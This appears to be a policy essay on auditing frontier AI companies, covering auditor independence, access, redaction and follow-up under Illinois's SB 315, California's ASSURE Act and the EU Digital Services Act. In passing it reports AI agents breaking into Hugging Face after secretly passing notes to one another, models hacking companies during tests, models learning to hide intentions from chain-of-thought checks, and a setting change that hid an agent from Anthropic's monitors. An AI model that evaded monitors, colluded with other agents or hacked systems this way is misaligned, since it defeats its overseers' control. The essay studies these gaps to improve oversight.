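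The auditor should have no other business with the developer or its direct rivals during the audit. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that an auditor's objectivity is doubtful when it checks controls it helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter professional rules, but the point is sound, and the White House accord does not address it. The public body should also approve the scope of the audit, since a company that cannot choose a lenient auditor may try to keep a good one from examining the worst problems.

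None of this works well without rechecks. Each year, a separate team that does not compete for audit contracts should repeat a random sample of each auditor's checkable findings without warning. Gujarat used 20%, which is a reasonable starting point. An auditor whose findings repeatedly fail these rechecks should lose assignments and eventually its accreditation. For findings that rest on judgement, the team can check whether the auditor gathered the evidence and reported it fairly, even if the team would have reached a different conclusion.

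The trial did not test cooling-off periods, so the case for them depends on the incentive and on practice in other fields. The strictest rule should apply to future jobs. Nobody should discuss employment with the developer during an audit they are working on, and the lead auditors should wait a year or two before joining the company. New York's bill S10373 would let the state set a waiting period for verifiers' employees. For past jobs, auditors could disclose everything from the previous four years, as *PNAS* authors do. They could also stay out of decisions about any company that they left within the last year or two or still own shares in. A longer ban would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

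Payment rules cannot remove the remaining pressure on auditors, which comes from the company's control over access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree on access rights before a review starts, so that the company cannot cut the evaluator off after a worrying discovery. That agreement protects the current review, but the company could still decline to invite the auditor back for the next one. To prevent this, the law would have to give access to whichever auditor the public body assigns.

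## How much an auditor must see and test

A law that assigned every developer an auditor and guaranteed that auditor access would still have to specify what the auditor could see and test. Access to files alone may not be enough, because they can reveal a missing signature but may not reveal a weak filter until someone attacks it.

### Four ways to check one claim

The invented company from earlier reported that its filters blocked 96% of dangerous requests, just above the 95% it had promised. An auditor can check that figure by reading the company's documents, interviewing its staff, repeating its test or running a new one. Suppose the company had made several mistakes:

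| Method | A mistake it would catch | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | The log shows that the company tested an older version of the filters. | Staff removed the hardest requests and kept no record of it. |
| Interview staff | An engineer mentions the missing requests. | The test software counted crashed requests as blocked, and nobody noticed. |
| Repeat the test | On the auditor's own software, the filters block 88%. | Every request was in English, and the filters are weaker in other languages. |
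| Run new tests | The filters block only 80% when attackers switch languages. | Some customers get a version with weaker filters. |

New tests do not replace methods that take less work, such as reading company documents. Attacking the filters would not reveal that an engineer had warned against the release. Reading can also uncover counting errors. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers AI-automated research and found that Anthropic's summary of an internal survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

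A repeat test needs enough requests to give a reliable result. If the filters block 88% of dangerous requests, an auditor who reruns 20 of them at random has about a 29% chance of measuring a block rate of 95% or higher. With 100 requests, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

### Correct findings that mislead

Test results apply only to the system tested, no matter how many requests the auditor tries. An auditor of an AI company can make an "abstraction error", as Brundage and colleagues call it, in at least four ways.

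The simplest way to narrow an audit is to leave models out of it. A company might run one model in its public chatbot, sell a stronger one to a few large customers and keep a third for its own researchers. An auditor who tested only the chatbot's filters would learn nothing about the other two models. To address this, METR (2025) proposed in a November progress report to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, instead of for a single model.

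Settings can also change during or after an audit. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute was unable "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of GPT-5.5's safeguards. The institute's earlier findings may have been correct for the version it tested, but customers got a different version.

Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The invented company's filter might examine one message at a time, while a memory feature lets the model recall earlier conversations. Each could pass its own test, but a user could ask for one innocent-looking step a day and then have the model assemble the steps from memory. Groups of agents raise the same problem on a larger scale. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had passed notes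 to one another for months beforehand, which a test of a single agent would not have revealed.

The last error is to audit the product but not the security of the model's weights, which a thief could run without any filters. AI agents can also be attackers. In a Lawfare discussion of the Hugging Face breach, one speaker said that rogue agents had possibly gone on to compromise some of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. An auditor who tested only a public chatbot would not learn whether that infrastructure was secure.

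### Models used only inside the company

Internal models need extra attention because companies sometimes run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions. OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and its monitoring did not catch the agents' behaviour. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the public versions' monitoring and filters when they hacked three companies during testing. Gioino quotes Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, who suspects that the tests companies publish before a release have not always reflected how those companies used the model.

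A company has good reason to switch off some safeguards for a test, because it cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But the company then relies heavily on isolating the test from the outside world, and an auditor who examines only the public product would not check that isolation.

To cover internal use, the auditor needs to know which models staff are using, when they began using each one, which systems each model can reach and which safeguards are on. METR's pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came closest to this, but it covered only 16 February to 16 March 2026. An assessment limited to that period could not cover the Hugging Face breach that July, or a model brought into use even a day after the period ended.

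### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much access can vary even between the same two organisations. Two of them, a year apart, took about the same time but went very differently:

| | Review of the sabotage report, 2025 | Assessment of AI-driven acceleration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About ten weeks | About eleven weeks |
| Records | The unredacted report, an internal review of it, and sample data from tests | Internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI |
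| Staff interviews | One structured interview, plus calls about particular questions | About 15 |
| Hidden from the public | Some technical details, and Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Control over publication | Anthropic checked the text for secrets and changed nothing | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

The most useful discovery in the 2025 review came from a follow-up question. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions depended on. One concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions there may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its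 report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who didn't ask for details would have accepted it.

METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into newer models. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had completed only one such interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview offers only mild reassurance.

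METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR's main disagreement was over whether Claude Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing them down where Anthropic's tests would find them. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, but readers of the final review could no longer see all of METR's original objections.

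In 2026, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and did the same for the section on automated research. In its review of the original section, METR did not think the evidence adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because the staff survey was small and its answer options were too coarse. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including results from its own evaluations, which an auditor without the right to run tests would not have had. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

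#### The redacted evidence

In the November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

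Readers could not check much of this themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redactions cover a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said they were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These rights matter because readers who know that a conclusion rests on hidden evidence can at least trust it less.

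A gap between Anthropic's public and private reports shows what an outside reader can miss. The public report in August said that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

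Some redactions matter less. METR's published evaluation of GPT-5 left out details of OpenAI's checklist answers, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, who works at METR, said none of these omissions affected the conclusions. A narrow scope can hide more than a redaction. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach covered only that incident, and the speaker in the Lawfare discussion said other incidents at OpenAI had not yet been fully disclosed.

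### Evaluators placed inside companies

For most of these reviews, METR worked from outside the company and asked for what it needed. "Embedded" evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions as the company makes them, and speak directly to staff. This access should reduce an outside reviewer's most basic problem, not knowing what to ask for.

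Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

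These terms are better than the ones METR described three weeks later, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR started that assessment in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. If Anthropic applies the narrower categories to METR's next report, readers should see much more of the evidence.

Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That should pay for many more evaluators, but it also gives Accenture a large shared project with the company it examines. Anthropic acknowledges that no one has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, or settled how to fund them.

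OpenAI has chosen Goodfire to assess it from the inside. Goodfire specializes in the inner workings of AI models, which could help it find problems that never appear in a model's answers, but examining how executives approved a release takes different skills. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach was much narrower than its work inside Anthropic. Embedding arrangements therefore vary widely, and the company still decides which one to accept.

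### California's Assure Act

A California bill would take part of that decision away from companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. It would amend SB 53, the state's disclosure law, and place evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that much of what the public knows about recent incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports, and that accountability cannot rely on their willingness to share.

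The bill would also require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. That would address the problem of internal models more directly than a yearly audit, because the developer would have to complete the assessment before staff started using the model. The developer would still write the assessment itself, but an evaluator already on site could compare it with what staff then did.

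Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current figure. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

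California's Attorney General is a formal co-sponsor of the bill, and Mowshowitz, a writer who strongly supports it, expects legislators to fix some technical issues. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft federal Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposals.

### Whether access produces evidence

Doubts about embedding started almost as soon as companies announced it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful now that key companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. In October, Evelyn Aswad followed with an article on the legal and policy site Just Security about "Some Inconvenient Questions" concerning independent evaluations of frontier AI.

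The distinction in the Brookings title is real, because an evaluator with a company laptop could open thousands of documents without learning whether the filters work. Even the right documents may be inconclusive. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

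Staffing also limits what auditors can learn. METR's November team spent roughly 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, on a single question. An audit of a whole safety plan might cover dozens of questions.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic socially, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees, which could make the ties closer.

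Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks, but Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Still, it goes too far to conclude that METR is no meaningful check, because METR got Anthropic to correct a mistaken answer in 2025 and said publicly in 2026 that one of Anthropic's arguments lacked adequate support. METR has no protection if Anthropic no longer wants to hear from it, which is why the Assure Act would have the state assign evaluators.

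### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything an auditor sees. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as computing and training details, is commercially sensitive. In 2025, METR accepted both reasons and judged the redactions in the sabotage report reasonable. It concluded that publishing the missing details would have done little for safety or transparency, or even caused some harm.

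The argument about acceleration is harder to assess. If a report explained exactly how Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress, rivals could copy the method, and everyone would have less time to make the resulting models safe. But redacting the explanation also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to see the full text and judge the redaction.

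These are mostly arguments against publishing information, and are weaker reasons for withholding it from an auditor. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved have access to the most restricted information, such as the abilities of an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a stricter agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that are too sensitive to hand over, although someone would have to check the summary.

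Google let outside evaluators test a small Gemini model in a secure enclave without seeing its weights. MINT Research reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions about harmful content in the same way. This undermines the claim that outside testing must expose a company's model weights. The public learned little from the tests, however, because AVERI, the other evaluator, gave its results to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score.

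The security argument is strongest for the weights, because each additional person who can copy them is another target for an attacker to bribe or hack. But an auditor rarely needs a copy. Running tests on the company's machines, with the company logging each session, is usually enough.

### The least an audit should include

An audit standard should require the auditor to use all four methods on the promises that matter most. At a minimum, the developer should provide:

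- a complete list of its frontier models, including those that only its staff use, with computing records that let the auditor look for missing ones;
- the unredacted safety plan, internal reviews, incident logs and raw test results behind every claim about severe risk;
- private interviews with staff whom the auditor selects, including anyone who objected to a release;
- enough access to repeat a random sample of its safety tests, with at least 100 requests for a filter like the invented company's;
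- the means to run at least one new test, designed by the auditor, on each safeguard the company relies on;
- a chance for security specialists to attack the systems that hold the weights.

This is roughly the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, with more emphasis on the security of the weights. The auditor should run the tests on the version in use, with its tools and memory switched on, and examine internal models under the safeguards that apply when staff use them. Each finding should name the version tested. When the company replaces the model, loosens a safeguard or gives the model access to new systems, the finding should lapse until the auditor has checked the change.

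The time allowed for an audit should depend on the work involved. METR needed ten or eleven weeks for each of two fairly narrow reviews, so a full audit done in the month before a release would probably rely on the company's own documents. If the auditor runs out of time, or the company refuses a request, the public report should list the claims the auditor could not check as a result.

The company could ask for redactions in categories fixed before the audit begins. The auditor should decide whether each request fits those categories, disclose which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, and give a public body the full text. If the company revises its report in response to the audit, the auditor should publish its original objections with the final ones.

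## What happens after an auditor reports a failure

Suppose the invented company's auditor gets all the access it needs and drafts a report with two findings. The filters on the newest model block 88% of dangerous requests instead of the promised 95%, and the safety officer signed the release report a day late. Users are no safer until somebody fixes the filters, and the finding has to go through several people first.

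| Step | What should happen | What could stop it under Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The company corrects factual errors. | The act sets no time limit for comments, so the company could argue for months. |
| Board | Directors read the full findings. | Nobody has to show them the report. |
| Redaction | The company removes only genuine secrets. | The company decides what counts as one. |
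| Publication | The public can read the findings. | The 30-day deadline starts only when the company receives the report. |
| Regulator | Officials check the findings and ask questions. | Officials get the redacted copy. |
| Repair | The company fixes the filters. | The act sets no deadline. |
| Penalty | The Attorney General sues. | The evidence is behind a redaction, or the fine is too small to matter. |

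### From the draft to the board

Showing the company a draft makes sense because the auditor may have tested the wrong version of the filters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving the company a limited time to point out factual errors, while the evaluator keeps control of the text. Sharing drafts can also get the evaluator more access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so that the investigators could address limitations in earlier versions of their report. The investigation took six days instead of the planned two.

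Corrections can turn into negotiation. A company may press the auditor to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if it exposed a serious weakness. In Illinois, a company could also read an unfavorable draft, dismiss the auditor and hire another. It would then publish only the new auditor's report, and the act does not require it to mention the first auditor. American public companies, by contrast, must tell investors within four business days when their financial auditor leaves, and describe any recent disagreements.

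Inside the company, a finding often goes first to the people whose work it criticises. A safety officer who signed a document late, for example, has a reason to play that down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes making one senior employee formally accountable for the response and sending serious or unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Illinois requires large developers to share employees' internal safety complaints with their directors every quarter, but does not require them to share the audit report with directors.

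Companies sometimes fix a reported failure without being required to. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found a bug that left some agents' calls to helper agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But METR's public report does not describe any procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused.

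### Who can read the full report in Illinois

The developer makes the redactions and may remove what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

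DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly supports this reading and, if anything, is stricter. One clause requires the developer to send a redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The next gives both access on request, but again "with redactions". A summary by the law firm Cooley says only that officials receive "the audit report", which could lead readers to think that officials get the full version.

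The act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might have one. It also preserves existing legal rights and remedies. If the Attorney General sued, a court could probably order the company to hand over the unredacted report.

The Attorney General may never find a reason to sue if the company has blacked out the 88% figure. A company that redacts too much risks a fine for failing to send a "compliant document", but officials would have to suspect excessive redaction from the company's own description of what it removed. The auditor may be unable to alert them, because the company can impose confidentiality requirements and the act does not expressly let the auditor take a concern to the state.

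#### The arguments for redaction

A published weakness can help attackers until somebody fixes it. In the March exercise, METR also found that Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from its coding tool, Claude Code. Changing one setting removed that label and hid an agent from the monitors.

Brundage and colleagues add that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A reader who sees "88%" may not know whether the remaining 12% were recipes for a pathogen or harmless textbook questions that the test misclassified.

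Developers also worry about lawsuits. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. A company that fears its audit may write less down and tell the auditor less. This is a real drawback, but the act does not list embarrassment or legal exposure as grounds for redaction.

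Most of this supports a shorter public report but does little to justify withholding findings from the Attorney General. The strongest remaining worry is that hackers might steal the state's copy, and officials could reduce that risk by reading the full report at the company's offices. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company and the body overseeing its auditor both receive the full findings, including confidential material. The bill pending in New York would let officials read the full report on request.

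### The missing deadline and the small fine

Even if the Attorney General learns about the 88%, the company can keep selling the model in the meantime. The auditor's report must include any recommendations for complying better, but the company does not have to follow them or reply.

The Attorney General can sue, but the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. A company that barely qualifies as a large developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, so that fine is less than a day's revenue. If all its revenue came from this model, taking the model offline for two weeks to repair the filters would lose it about $19 million, so a company that cared only about money would leave the model online and pay the fine.

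The act does not define how to count violations. A court might count each release with weak filters as a separate violation, so the fines would add up, but developers cannot yet know whether a court would do this.

### Whether AI companies act on outside findings

No auditor has yet reported under the Illinois law, so the best evidence about how AI companies respond comes from outside evaluations. Harvard's Belfer Center published the largest study of the question, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026. It covers 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, taken from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

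The researchers then looked for adverse findings that a company could have acted on. They identified 211 that concerned a specific model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety plans. Of the findings they could trace to a model or developer, 179 met the criteria for significant risk they had set beforehand.

For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They documented some government policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

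Companies may have fixed some of the problems behind the 86% of serious warnings that the study counts as having no response, because it counts only responses that the company documented. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a repair, since announcing it means admitting the flaw. METR's account of the monitoring bug would not by itself count as a company response, however fast the repair was. The sample also leaves out anything that evaluators told companies only in private, which may be where they have the most influence before a release. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which both argue for deeper outside scrutiny.

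The study does establish that outsiders usually cannot tell whether anyone acted on a reported failure. This is a problem for the view that publicity will make companies behave responsibly, because the public cannot reward companies for making repairs, or criticise them for failing to, without knowing whether the repairs were made.

#### Did an evaluation ever change a release?

To show this, an outsider would need to know what the company planned to release before it saw the finding, what it released afterwards and why it changed its mind. Companies rarely publish their earlier plans. Outside groups had tested Astra when OpenAI limited who could use its most advanced cyber abilities, but OpenAI might have imposed the same limits without those tests. The federal government did delay the release of GPT-5.6, but according to Transformer, the outcome depended mostly on politics.

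The public record can therefore show that an outside finding changed a safeguard, as it did with Anthropic's monitoring, or a company's written risk assessment. But it isn't enough to tell how often findings have delayed or altered a release, which could be almost never or fairly often.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

The closest existing comparison is the EU's Digital Services Act. Its heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines, which at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month. Article 37 requires each of them to hire an independent auditor every year. As with AI safety plans, the company assesses its own risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, then chooses and pays the auditor. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added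 ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, so OpenAI will need one of these audits too.

The European rules for what follows an audit are much tougher than those in Illinois:

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which officials get the full report? | None automatically | The Commission and a national regulator |
| When must the public version appear? | Within 30 days of the company receiving the report | Within three months |
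| Must the company answer the auditor's recommendations? | No | Yes, within a month, with reasons for any it rejects |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Can the company replace a critical auditor? | Yes | Yes |

For a company with $500 million in revenue, the European maximum would be $30 million.

#### What the auditors concluded

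Audit results look worse when counted by platform than by obligation, because a single failed obligation makes a platform's overall opinion negative. In the first year, 18 of 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Compact (2026) counts 19 negative opinions among the 23 platforms due for an audit in the second year. For individual obligations, KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two years, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments.

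Auditors were lenient about the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are the duties that most resemble an AI safety plan. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-year reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process. At least three auditors, those of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had one. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) similarly criticises auditors' apparent reluctance to interpret the law.

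The auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. Readers therefore learned least about the platforms that already worried the regulator. An industry group of large accounting firms had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in such cases, saying the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects the firms also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

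#### X and its auditors

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored that advice. It gave X the first year's only negative opinions on assessing and reducing systemic risk. FTI found basic gaps in how X had examined the influence of its recommendation systems, content moderation and advertising. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never provided the document.

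The law required X to respond to FTI's audit, and X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, which gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) is its formal reply to BDO.

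The duty to reply had some value because the public knows that X refused and what reasons it gave. But it did not make X fix anything, and X could avoid hearing the same criticism again by switching auditors. The switch is also a reason to be careful with KPMG's figures, because negative opinions become rarer when an auditor who withholds judgement replaces one who finds failures, even if the platform is no safer.

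#### What the Commission found later

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. It had been investigating since 2023, before the first audits, so the audits did not prompt the investigation. The Commission had still not reached a decision on the systemic-risk failures that FTI had reported when Albert wrote later that month.

Enforcement has since picked up. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the Commission testing platforms' own risk assessments, particularly on children's safety and addictive design. The European Commission (2026) noted in a November round-up that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the act. TikTok's first auditor gave no opinion on systemic risk, so it will not have caught or ruled out any failures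 the Commission confirms there.

None of these cases shows the Commission confirming a failure that an auditor reported first. The audits may still be useful, because the Commission receives the full reports and may use them in open investigations.

Publication has been of limited use. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and the outlet that published it built a searchable library that AI assistants can query. Illinois will require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, but not the audit reports.

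### Rules for following up a finding

An audit standard should fix the timetable before the audit starts, while nobody knows whom it will hurt:

1. The company gets ten working days to correct facts in the draft. The auditor has the final word and publishes any disagreement that remains.
2. The auditor sends the full report to the company's board and the regulator on the day it is final.
3. The public version appears within 30 days, in a searchable format, with the auditor ruling on redactions. The auditor can hold back the details of an unrepaired weakness until the company fixes it, but should disclose that a serious weakness exists.
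4. Within the same 30 days, the company publishes a reply to each recommendation. It either names a person responsible and a deadline, or explains why it refuses and what it will do instead.
5. The auditor repeats the failed test at the deadline and publishes the result.

A company that changes auditors should have to announce the change within days and describe any disagreement with the departing auditor, as public companies do. The departing auditor should be free to speak to the regulator, and the new one should have to report on every finding still open. An auditor should still have to give an opinion on the evidence it has seen, even if the regulator is investigating.

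The company should also record its planned release date, safeguards and access limits before it sees the auditor's findings, then record any changes and the reasons for them. The regulator could check that record immediately, and the public could see it after the release. Researchers could then count how often an audit changed a release.

Fines should rise with a company's revenue and with each day it is past a repair deadline. Otherwise delay will often be the cheapest choice, as it is for the company with the $1 million fine.

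#### When a finding should delay a release

Delay makes sense when the release depends on the safeguard that failed. It makes little sense for a late signature.

| Finding | Model not yet released | Model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard that the plan requires for release fails its test. | The release waits until a repaired version passes. | The company repairs it within days or switches off the dangerous abilities until it can. |
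| The company refuses the access needed to check such a safeguard. | The release waits until the auditor can check. | The company gives access within days or faces the same restrictions. |
| The company missed a paperwork deadline but the safeguards work. | No delay | The company fixes its procedure before the next release. |

Without the rule on refused access, a company with weak filters would be better off refusing the auditor access than letting it test the filters.

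A finding that can stop a release also needs stronger evidence than one that only goes into a report. If filters really block 96% of dangerous requests, an auditor who tries 100 at random has about a 21% chance of measuring less than 95%. With 1,000 requests, that chance falls to about 5%, and filters that block only 88% would almost certainly fail. The auditor should run a larger test before anyone delays a release, and the company should be able to challenge the result within a few days.

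The regulator should make the final decision on whether to hold back a model after a bad audit. An auditor with its own veto would face enormous pressure, and possibly a ruinous lawsuit, from its client. Illinois would have to amend its law, because SB 315 gives no official that power.

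## Whether enough auditors and reliable tests exist

A regulator should hold back a model over a poor audit result only if the auditor was competent and the tests were sound. In June 2026, a month before Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, technology trade groups asked him to veto it, arguing that nobody was ready to do these audits.

In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*, Bos (2026) argues against the act on behalf of the trade group NetChoice. The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but Bos argues that nobody has written such standards for the safety of frontier models, nobody certifies the auditors, and there is no agreed method. Bos says developers would have to risk a fine or hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". Bos also warns about the cost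 to start-ups, but this point is weaker because the audit requirement applies only to large developers.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) worries more about what the audits would achieve. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) predicts inconsistent results and "process for process's sake". CCIA wanted Illinois to follow Virginia and Connecticut by first studying whether qualified auditors exist and which standards they would apply. NYU Stern reports that the Chamber of Progress also called the audit requirement premature.

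One Illinois legislator complained that nothing in the state's AI bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments that week set out who could do the audits and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

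### Audit laws that came before the profession

NYU Stern replies that companies, auditors and officials have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditors and methods. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to hire these auditors, endorsed the bill, so neither seems to have thought compliance impossible.

Both sides can cite the early history of financial auditing. Britain made company audits compulsory in 1844, before accountants there had any professional body. Many of the auditors were shareholders with no training, and Parliament dropped the general requirement in 1856. It brought compulsory audits back in 1900, when chartered accountants were well established.

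The United States had an organised accounting profession but no agreed auditing standards when Congress passed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which required audits of companies selling shares to the public. In 1938 investigators discovered that executives at the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented roughly $19 million of inventory and unpaid customer bills. The auditors had not visited the warehouses because normal practice did not require it. The profession changed that practice the following year, and in 1948 it adopted its first set of "generally accepted auditing standards", the phrase that Illinois now uses.

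So an audit law can work before standards are finished, and it may prompt people to write them. But American accountants learned partly from a fraud that their audits had missed. The harm would be far greater if an AI audit failed to detect that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

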